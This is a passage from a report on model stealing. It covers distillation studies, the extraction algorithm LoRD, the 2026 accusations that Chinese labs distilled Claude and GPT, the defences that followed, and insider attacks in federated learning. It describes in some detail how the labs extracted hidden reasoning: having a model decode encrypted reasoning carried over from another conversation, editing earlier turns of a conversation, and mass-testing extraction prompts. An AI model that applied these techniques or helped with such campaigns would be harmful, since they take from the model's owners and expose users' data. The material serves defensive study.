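The paper also reports a baseline missing from the main image experiments, a model trained without the target. Trained on a tenth of MNLI's real labelled examples, about 39,000 sentence pairs, this baseline reached 81.9%, while a copy trained on 3.9 million Wikipedia queries reached 79.3%. An attacker who could get those labels would have had no reason to steal the model. Stealing the SQuAD model made more sense, because the copy scored 86.1 and a model trained on a tenth of the real data scored 84.1.

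Krishna and colleagues also trained five SQuAD models that differed only in their random starting points. On ordinary test questions, these models agreed with one another at 90.4 F1, while the copy agreed with its target at 86.6. On nonsense questions about Wikipedia passages, the five models agreed at 53.0, while the copy and target agreed at 59.2. The copy had apparently picked up some of the target's peculiarities, but mainly on nonsense questions.

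### Imitating ChatGPT

In 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Stanford's Alpaca was an early example. Vicuna was another, and Vicuna's developers claimed it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Their base models were GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two versions of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion). For broad imitation, they gathered ChatGPT conversations that users had made public, including about 50,000 from the website ShareGPT, so they didn't have to query OpenAI. For narrow imitation, they gave ChatGPT examples from the factual-knowledge test Natural Questions and had it write 6,000 similar questions with answers.

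At first the broad copies looked very good. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and rated around 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The scores on Natural Questions were much less flattering:

| Model | No imitation | Broad imitation | Narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
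| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The broad copies also failed to improve on tests of coding and general knowledge, even with more imitation data. Larger base models did improve the results.

The crowd workers had mostly been judging style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time before imitation and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the copy answered a technical question in the same confident format as ChatGPT but got everything wrong.

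Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a weak base model can't match ChatGPT broadly without an enormous amount of imitation data, but that copying one narrow ability is feasible. The Natural Questions scores may exaggerate both the weakness of broad imitation and the success of narrow imitation, because the test requires an exact match. This favours short answers over conversational ones, and the narrow training data consisted of short answers. The researchers suggest that the conversational data conflicted with the format of the tests. They also used only simple fine-tuning and left open whether preference training would have worked better.

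### Learning from reasoning traces

The next wave of distillation used models that reason at length before answering. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes training one such model, R1, mainly with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to maths and coding problems. The company then distilled R1 into several smaller models and released them. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that these did better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning. DeepSeek owned the teacher, so this wasn't theft, but it showed how much a small model could learn from full reasoning traces.

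Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used far less data from a closed model to get a large improvement in another model. They sent 59,029 questions to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose API returned its reasoning at the time. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then picked 1,000 examples from 50 fields, favouring long reasoning traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

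| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model for s1 | – | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1, made to think longer | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the target | – | 60.0% | – | – |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
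| DeepSeek-R1, its teacher | – | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

AIME and MATH500 consist of competition maths problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level science questions. To make s1 reason for longer, the researchers added the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Part of its score comes from this technique, which has nothing to do with Gemini. AIME has only 30 problems, so the final gap between s1 and Gemini is a single problem. Matching Gemini on competition maths doesn't show that s1 matches it on other tasks.

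In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) used openly released teachers and ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build the training data. Collecting up to 16 answers per question helped because it provided much more data. QwQ-32B was the best teacher, even though it scored lower than R1 on the tests. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B averaged 55.3% over 12 tests, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size.

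### Closed reasoning models in 2026

Commercial APIs now commonly show a short summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested whether the answers and summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini were still useful for training. They bought 10,000 responses for $173. In some runs, they used a second model, trained on an open model's traces, to write plausible reasoning to go with each answer. The results for one copy, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were:

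| Training data | MATH500 | JEEBench (science and maths) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Its answers with reasoning written by a model trained on R1's traces | 76.0% | 43.7% | 28.9% |
| R1's own traces and answers, without GPT-5.4 mini | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

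Training on answers or summaries alone made the copy worse. Adding reasoning helped, but the last row shows that the attacker could have got most of this gain from R1, which is openly available. Using GPT-5.4 mini added 3.8 percentage points on MATH500, made no difference on JEEBench, and lowered the coding score. For a second copy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, the paper emphasises that adding reasoning to the answers and summaries raised the MATH500 score from 16.4% to 52.4%. Training that copy on R1's own traces gave 59.6%.

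The target mattered more when the attacker had only a weak open model. The Qwen copy scored 63.2% on MATH500 and 19.7% on JEEBench when trained on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's own traces. Using those traces to reconstruct reasoning for GPT-5.4 mini's answers raised the scores to 73.2% and 31.6%. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to be most useful against targets much stronger than any model the attacker already has. Their experiment can't confirm this, because R1 was about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests.

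In a separate comparison, increasing the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000 also raised the MATH500 score from 67.0% to 80.8%, although 67.0% is below the untrained model's score. None of the copies came close to GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 91.4% on MATH500 and 85.1% on JEEBench.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a stage that Zhang and colleagues left out, training the copies with reinforcement learning after distillation. Copies trained on reasoning reconstructed from the summaries of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini then performed about as well as those trained on the same models' full traces. This suggests that distillation may only have to give the copy a good starting point for reinforcement learning.

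### Why the later copies did better

The successes of 2025 and 2026 contradict the 2023 result less than they seem to. Gudibande and colleagues had predicted that better base models would help more than additional imitation data, and the later studies started from much better models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already solve 84% of MATH500 before Muennighoff and colleagues trained it. Their thousand examples probably taught it to work through problems at length using what it already knew, since so few examples could hardly have taught it much new mathematics.

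The later studies also mostly tested maths, science and coding, the subjects of their training data, so their results are closer to the narrow imitation that had already worked in 2023. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, the 7-billion-parameter *OpenThoughts* model scored 10.2%, below its base model's 12.7%.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen on R1's responses to the same 10,000 questions, with and without the reasoning traces. Qwen scored 43.7% on JEEBench when trained with the traces and 21.6% when trained on the answers alone, which is worse than it scored without this training.

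There is only weak evidence that attackers need to check the answers. Only 53.6% of the solutions used to train s1 were correct, according to the team's automatic grader. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of removing bad answers, and none improved the results significantly. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), keeping every example with a correct final answer produced better student models than keeping only those whose reasoning a person had approved, probably because the stricter filter removed too many useful examples. The choice of questions seems to matter more. When Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 examples at random, by length alone or by variety alone, AIME scores fell by around 30% on average.

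### Letting the copy learn from its own answers

Developers usually train chat models on people's preferences between answers so that the models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, a process called alignment. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) argue in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* that plain fine-tuning copies such models poorly because it makes the copy memorise particular answers. Their method, LoRD, imitates preference training without needing anyone to state a preference.

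The copy first writes two answers of its own to a prompt. Training then moves it towards the target's answer, and the attacker checks how the probabilities of the copy's two answers have changed. If the first rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and the second falls from 0.12 to 0.09, the first is probably more like the target's answer. It becomes the preferred answer, y⁺, and the other becomes the rejected one, y⁻. The basic loss for the prompt is

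L = ln[ P(y⁻) / P(y⁺) ] + clip( ln[ P(y⁻) / P(y_target) ] ).

The first term makes the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. The second term does the same for the target's answer, and the clip function limits this term's influence. Without the second term, training did not converge.

The researchers used LoRD to copy GPT-3.5-turbo's behaviour on particular tasks into Llama 3 8B, with fewer than 100 queries per task. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 64 queries raised Llama's accuracy from 62.2% to 78.5%, compared with 76.0% for plain fine-tuning and 82.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo itself. Fine-tuning that also used GPT-3.5-turbo's token probabilities reached 75.9%, so hiding those probabilities would not have hindered this attacker.

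LoRD reached its best PIQA score with about 87% fewer queries than plain fine-tuning needed, but that figure comes from a single task. For German-to-English translation with 16 queries, LoRD scored 30.8 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and plain fine-tuning scored 30.2. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The model scored 13.0 before training. It can't have learned German from 16 examples, so it must already have been able to translate German and learned mainly how to present its translations.

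The paper's theoretical argument that LoRD needs fewer queries is also of limited practical use. By the paper's estimate, plain fine-tuning needs on the order of V^q · V^r queries to cover all possible text, where V is the vocabulary size and q and r are the lengths of the prompt and answer. LoRD replaces V^r with a constant, but for a prompt of ordinary length, V^q alone is far more queries than any attacker could make.

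Liang and colleagues also tried using the target as a judge, asking it which of the copy's two translations was better. This gave a BLEU-4 score of at most 22.8, compared with 27.1 for LoRD in the same test. With 256 queries instead of 16, the score fell to about 5. Their explanation is that the judge often had to choose between two bad translations, so the copy had no good one to learn from.

### What a copy inherits

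A distilled model learns skills mainly on the kinds of task in its training data, and only as far as its base model can support them. It learns the original model's style much more easily, so a short conversation is a poor test of whether it has copied the original's abilities.

Safety behaviour can also pass to the copy. Gudibande and colleagues found that their ChatGPT imitations became less toxic with more training data, as they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. The thief therefore benefits from the owner's expensive safety training. Liang and colleagues copied safety behaviour deliberately, using prompts from two collections made for safety research. On one of them, SafeRLHF, the toxicity score of Llama's answers fell from 7.92 to 4.87 with plain fine-tuning and to 3.55 with LoRD. The transfer was uneven, though, and the LoRD copy's profanity score was 2.84, slightly above the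 original model's 2.80.

In both studies, the training data contained examples of the target behaving safely. A dataset of maths problems contains few or no such examples, so a copy trained on it would have little chance to learn when to refuse. Its safety would depend mostly on the base model and how fine-tuning changed it.

A copy may even pick up traits that don't appear in the text it is trained on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning and found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in an open Qwen model.

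They saw the effect only when teacher and student shared the same base model. The effect is therefore less likely when someone trains an open model on the outputs of an unrelated closed one, though it could still matter if the target and the copy started from the same public model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

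## The distillation campaigns reported in 2026

In 2026, American AI companies, and later the US government, accused Chinese AI developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. After DeepSeek released R1 at the start of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had accused it of "inappropriately" distilling OpenAI's models to train R1, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. The 2026 disclosures were more specific, naming companies and often giving the number of accounts and exchanges, where an exchange is one prompt and the model's response.

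### The February disclosures

On 12 February, OpenAI wrote to the US House Select Committee on China. According to Just Security, an online journal on law and security policy, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. The same month, Google's threat intelligence group published a report on distillation and other hostile uses of AI.

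The most detailed allegations came on 23 February, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, said that three Chinese labs had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Lab | Exchanges | What it sought | Specific grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
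| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision, operating a computer | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use in long, multi-step tasks | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted MiniMax's public product plans |

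Anthropic also compared IP addresses and, in some cases, had help from other companies that had seen the same activity. It expressed high confidence in all three attributions.

DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, at 150,000 exchanges. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. In others, it asked Claude to grade answers, and it could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a lab gained, since s1 needed only 1,000 examples.

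Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The labs reached Claude through commercial proxy services that resell access to American models. One of these networks ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. This mixing makes a campaign harder to detect and its requests harder to attribute to the lab, so the exact counts warrant caution.

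Anthropic's response in February focused mostly on detection. It had built classifiers to recognise distillation and tools to spot coordinated accounts, and it was sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and authorities. It had also tightened checks on education, security research and startup accounts. It was still developing changes that would make Claude's outputs less useful for training.

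Built In reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also working together to counter the practice. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April that the leading companies had had "mixed success" in detecting misuse of all kinds. They have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

### Anthropic's report on seven labs

On 10 September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added allegations against seven Chinese labs, including the three the company had named in February.

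| Lab | Period counted | Exchanges | What the lab did, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected reasoning traces to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed its customers' requests to Claude and collected reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | The same |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected and cleaned reasoning traces, and sought cyber capabilities |
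| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude to make training data |
| SenseTime | – | Not given | Bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude |
| MiniMax | – | Not given | Set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to harvest users' exchanges |

The five counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times its February count. Some of the increase could reflect better detection, and the periods are too different for a proper comparison.

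The totals also include exchanges that did not directly produce training examples. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges in one ten-day period to Zhipu and said Zhipu used most of them to clean reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and development, such as building training environments and studying model architectures.

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. A fixed instruction in each request made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. The campaign targeted Claude's ability in software engineering and other long tasks. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another. Some of these accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

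Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using Kimi or a DeepSeek model but got Claude's answers. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. These requests are valuable to a distiller because they show what real users ask and don't look like the repetitive prompts that detectors search for.

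This practice also exposed customers' data. Anthropic describes a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who uploaded surveillance footage of one person for Kimi to analyse. Moonshot forwarded the request to an American company. DeepSeek relayed requests that exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

Anthropic tried to protect Claude's reasoning by returning an encrypted reference to it instead of the full text. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by taking a reference from one conversation and having Claude turn it back into text in another. One lab, which Anthropic doesn't name, first tested over 12,000 requests, each using a different extraction technique. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

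According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to obtain cyber capabilities from Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu employees then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival company's best model, which they considered less protected. If this account is right, safeguards against cyber misuse can also hinder distillation, but they may also lead the distiller to use another company's models instead.

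Anthropic listed several new countermeasures:

- It tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together.
- Claude summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training.
- Fable 5.1 stops new API accounts from altering the earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning.
- Suspicious accounts may have to verify their identity or lose access.

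None of these would have stopped SenseTime from buying transcripts that resellers had already collected. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) also considers direct attacks easier to stop than the buying of other people's conversations.

### The US government's advisory

Also in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made their own accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. All except StepFun were also in Anthropic's September report.

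The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The capabilities they listed include reasoning, software engineering, legal work, customer service and creative writing.

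They recommended that American companies share intelligence with one another and monitor for unusual usage, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. They also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get altered answers too.

The advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The agencies themselves date R1's release to early 2025, so neither model could have contributed to the original version. DeepSeek kept updating R1 and V3 under the same names, so the agencies may have meant later versions and given the wrong end date. In that case, much of the list would have no bearing on the original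 R1, which made DeepSeek famous.

The section on Moonshot has other oddities. It lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI released that model for anyone to download and use. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and it discusses Fable in the Zhipu case. The agencies may have had information that Anthropic didn't publish, but the advisory is still weak evidence about which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

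### OpenAI's account of a July campaign

At the end of September, OpenAI described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the activity began on 1 July, and that on 24 and 25 July OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and said it had stopped the whole campaign by 28 July.

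As in Anthropic's cases, the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to write it out. They didn't break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases. OpenAI attributed a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot, but didn't know whether everyone involved belonged to a single operation.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI did not give a success rate, name the models involved or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. The 16,000 requests therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's 23 million exchanges for Moonshot. OpenAI counted attempts that matched one extraction pattern over two days, while Anthropic counted everything it attributed to the lab over three months.

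OpenAI banned or restricted accounts and stopped people from replaying another user's reasoning. It also added checks that hold back an answer if it seems about to expose hidden reasoning. Versions of its models hosted by partner companies didn't yet have all the same protections.

### Claims that the defences work

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the same claim as a 10- to 100-fold drop in the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted.

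Anthropic's new defences restrict the movement of reasoning between accounts, and a two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract it, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Persistent abusers face bans, usage limits and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic said the classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of cases, and that the company had turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

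A cut of this size would still leave a determined lab with plenty of data. If it applied evenly to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain, which is more than the 1.2 million examples Guha and colleagues used to train their 7-billion-parameter model. Anthropic also can't count extraction it fails to detect, and some distillers may have moved to other companies' models. The claim is plausible for known attacks on Claude's reasoning, but it doesn't show that Chinese labs learned 90% less.

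OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, reports tests in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had generated for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning about the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese account of the post. The results combine six attacking models.

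OpenAI trained the new models to refuse extraction requests. If someone edits an earlier message in a conversation, the API now discards the reasoning that followed it. Older, less protected models can no longer read the new models' hidden reasoning.

An average success rate may understate the remaining risk, because attackers can choose the techniques that work best. The lab that tested 12,000 requests against Claude was searching for the few that worked. A defence that stops 99.8% of attempts could still fail if the remaining 0.2% share a method that works reliably.

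OpenAI also tested how much its hidden reasoning helps a distiller. It trained two copies of the same student model on a stronger model's programming and defensive security work, one with the exact reasoning and the other with the summaries that customers normally get. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the copy trained with exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it did better only at the highest level of computing power tested, while the copy trained with summaries did better at lower levels.

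OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning may limit the transfer of cyber capabilities, but the result supports only a modest version of that conclusion. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result, that copies trained on reconstructed reasoning can catch up with those trained on full traces.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI was still acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace had risen significantly over the summer. According to OKdiario, OpenAI attributed some of the distillation attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot.

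### How strong is the evidence?

Almost all of these figures come from companies that compete with the accused or from a government in a technological rivalry with China. Anthropic also has a policy interest, because it supports restrictions on chip exports to China. In a February post, it argued that distillation undermines these restrictions but also strengthens the case for them, because distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. The post contains counts, descriptions and one approximate prompt, but no logs that would let an outsider check who sent the requests.

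The general accusation is still credible. Anthropic and OpenAI separately described the same technique and linked it to Moonshot. They share information, so their attributions may not be fully independent, but outside researchers confirmed that the technique worked. According to Tom's Hardware, their paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, dated 10 August, describes tests in early July. The researchers gave encrypted reasoning from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's leading models to weaker models from the same companies, which wrote it out in plain text. The attacks stopped working after the companies acknowledged the report.

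Chinese researchers have also published some of their distillation work. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published by The Straits Times in November, describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers show that distillation from American models was common, but not that the labs used fake accounts or secretly passed on their customers' requests. The public still has to rely mostly on the accusers' word for those allegations.

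The companies' warnings about safety are too broad. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards don't transfer to a distilled model. This is true of safeguards outside the model, such as the classifiers that screen requests. But a distilled model can learn safe behaviour from its training data, as the ChatGPT imitations did, although the data from these campaigns probably contain few refusals.

### What the accused and Beijing have said

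The accused companies have said very little in public. None of the three that Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed reported the story. In July, Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 was produced by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters in October.

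At a meeting in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side called distillation a standard way to develop AI and was open to acting against actual theft, but made no firm commitments. In September, Martindale reported that China had threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

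Official Chinese documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Reuters found that they don't call for companies to distil American models. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of training data begins.

### How much did distillation contribute?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

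Neither estimate comes from training the same model with and without the American outputs, the experiment that would settle the question. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its September report gives no figures. Even if such a test showed a large gain, the gain might be different for a lab that already has good data and its own reinforcement learning.

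The size of the gap between Chinese and American models doesn't settle the question either. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that the best Chinese models do about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Distillation could help explain why the gap is so small, but so could Chinese labs' skill at getting more out of fewer chips, for which 80,000 Hours gives DeepSeek particular credit.

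Distillation probably made the accused labs' models cheaper to develop and better at coding and reasoning. The evidence doesn't justify calling it the core of their work, as the US agencies do.

### Is it theft?

Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and using an American model's answers to train a competitor is mainly a breach of contract. Reuters notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to develop competing models. Enforcing those terms against a Chinese company that hides behind resellers would be difficult. SenseTime may not have agreed to them if it only bought transcripts from someone else.

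LawAI, a group that studies AI law, considers a trade secret claim very unlikely to succeed under current US law. In the closest precedent it discusses, a competitor scraped a large number of life insurance quotes from the internet. The court let the trade secret claim proceed, but the case also involved a proprietary database and allegedly copied code. Extracting hidden reasoning may be closer to taking a secret than collecting ordinary answers is, because the companies encrypt the reasoning and try to keep it private. LawAI also mentions a recent lawsuit that alleged that tricking a model in this way was trade secret theft, but observers thought the claim highly questionable, and the parties settled before a court could decide.

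Copyright offers even less protection. The US Copyright Office doesn't register text that a machine produces without a human author, and OpenAI's terms assign whatever rights exist in the output to the customer. The strongest accusations are therefore about how the labs got access. Using stolen credit cards and API keys can be a crime regardless of what someone does with the model's answers.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies, would be "on the table" when covert distillation crosses into intellectual-property theft. In November, the Commerce Department referred Reuters to earlier statements from officials, including Bessent's. The US government also said on 16 November that it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

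Much of the argument over the word "theft" is about where to draw this line. After Anthropic's February post, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had accused the three labs of violating "corporate law", but in the post Anthropic alleged violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, points out that Google and OpenAI sell official ways to distil their models, and says an attack differs because it is intended to replicate the most advanced capabilities in a rival model. Permission is probably a clearer test, because nobody has to prove a motive. If the allegations are true, the campaigns were model stealing by the usual technical definition, even if no court would call them theft.

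Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on books, articles and websites without asking the authors. In June 2025, a US judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. AI companies generally argue that a model may learn from a text without its owner's consent, and a distiller could use the same argument to justify training on a model's answers.

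The companies' terms explicitly forbid this use, whereas many authors never had a contract with the companies that used their work. This makes the distiller's breach of contract clearer without weakening the authors' complaint. The charge of hypocrisy is strongest against the idea that a company owns whatever others can learn from its model. It doesn't excuse using stolen credentials or sending customers' private data to another company without telling them.

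## Model stealing in federated learning

A dishonest participant in ordinary federated learning rarely needs the attacks described so far, because the server gives every participant a complete copy of the model. Stealing is harder for outsiders, who can only query the finished model, and for participants in systems where each party holds just part of the model.

### One round of training

Google proposed federated learning in 2016 and used it to improve phone keyboards' predictions without collecting what people typed, according to *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024). Organisations such as hospitals can also use it to train a model together when they aren't allowed to share their records.

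One round of FedAvg, the standard method, has four steps:

1. The server sends the current global model to the clients.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data.
3. Each client sends the resulting parameters back.
4. The server averages them to make the next global model.

If client k has n_k training examples and returns the parameters w_k, the average is

w_new = Σₖ (n_k / n) · w_k,

where n is the total number of examples. Suppose three clients have 100, 100 and 200 examples, and return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for one of the weights. The third client counts for as much as the other two combined, so the new weight is 0.45.

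The returned parameters can reveal something about a client's data, so some systems use secure aggregation, which lets the server calculate the average without seeing any client's contribution. For example, two clients can agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its parameters and the other subtracts, so that it cancels out in the sum. Another option is homomorphic encryption, which lets the server do the arithmetic on encrypted parameters (Liang and Wang, 2023, *FedCIP*). Neither technique hides the global model from the clients, which need a readable copy to train.

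### Insiders who take the global model

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* that anyone who joins as a client can download the latest model. Whether taking it counts as theft depends on what the participants agreed. A hospital might have the right to use the shared model in its own clinics but not to sell it.

A free rider is a client who takes the model without contributing to it. The easiest way is to send the global model back unchanged. With ten clients of equal size, one free rider makes each round's improvement 10% smaller than if the server averaged only the nine honest clients. Secure aggregation makes free riders harder to notice because the server can't inspect individual contributions.

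Zhang and Ye (2025), in *FedThief*, consider a more aggressive insider, who wants a better model than the other participants get. The attackers sabotage the global model while building a private one. Each attacker keeps three models:

- One follows the global model, and the attacker uses it to produce harmful updates for the server.
- Another is the private model, which learns from the attackers' own data.
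- The last follows the harmful updates, so it shows what damage they do.

The attacker sets aside a fifth of its data and uses it to find the best way to combine the three models' predictions. The private model then learns partly from the true labels and partly from these combined predictions. The attacker still benefits from the honest clients' data through the first model.

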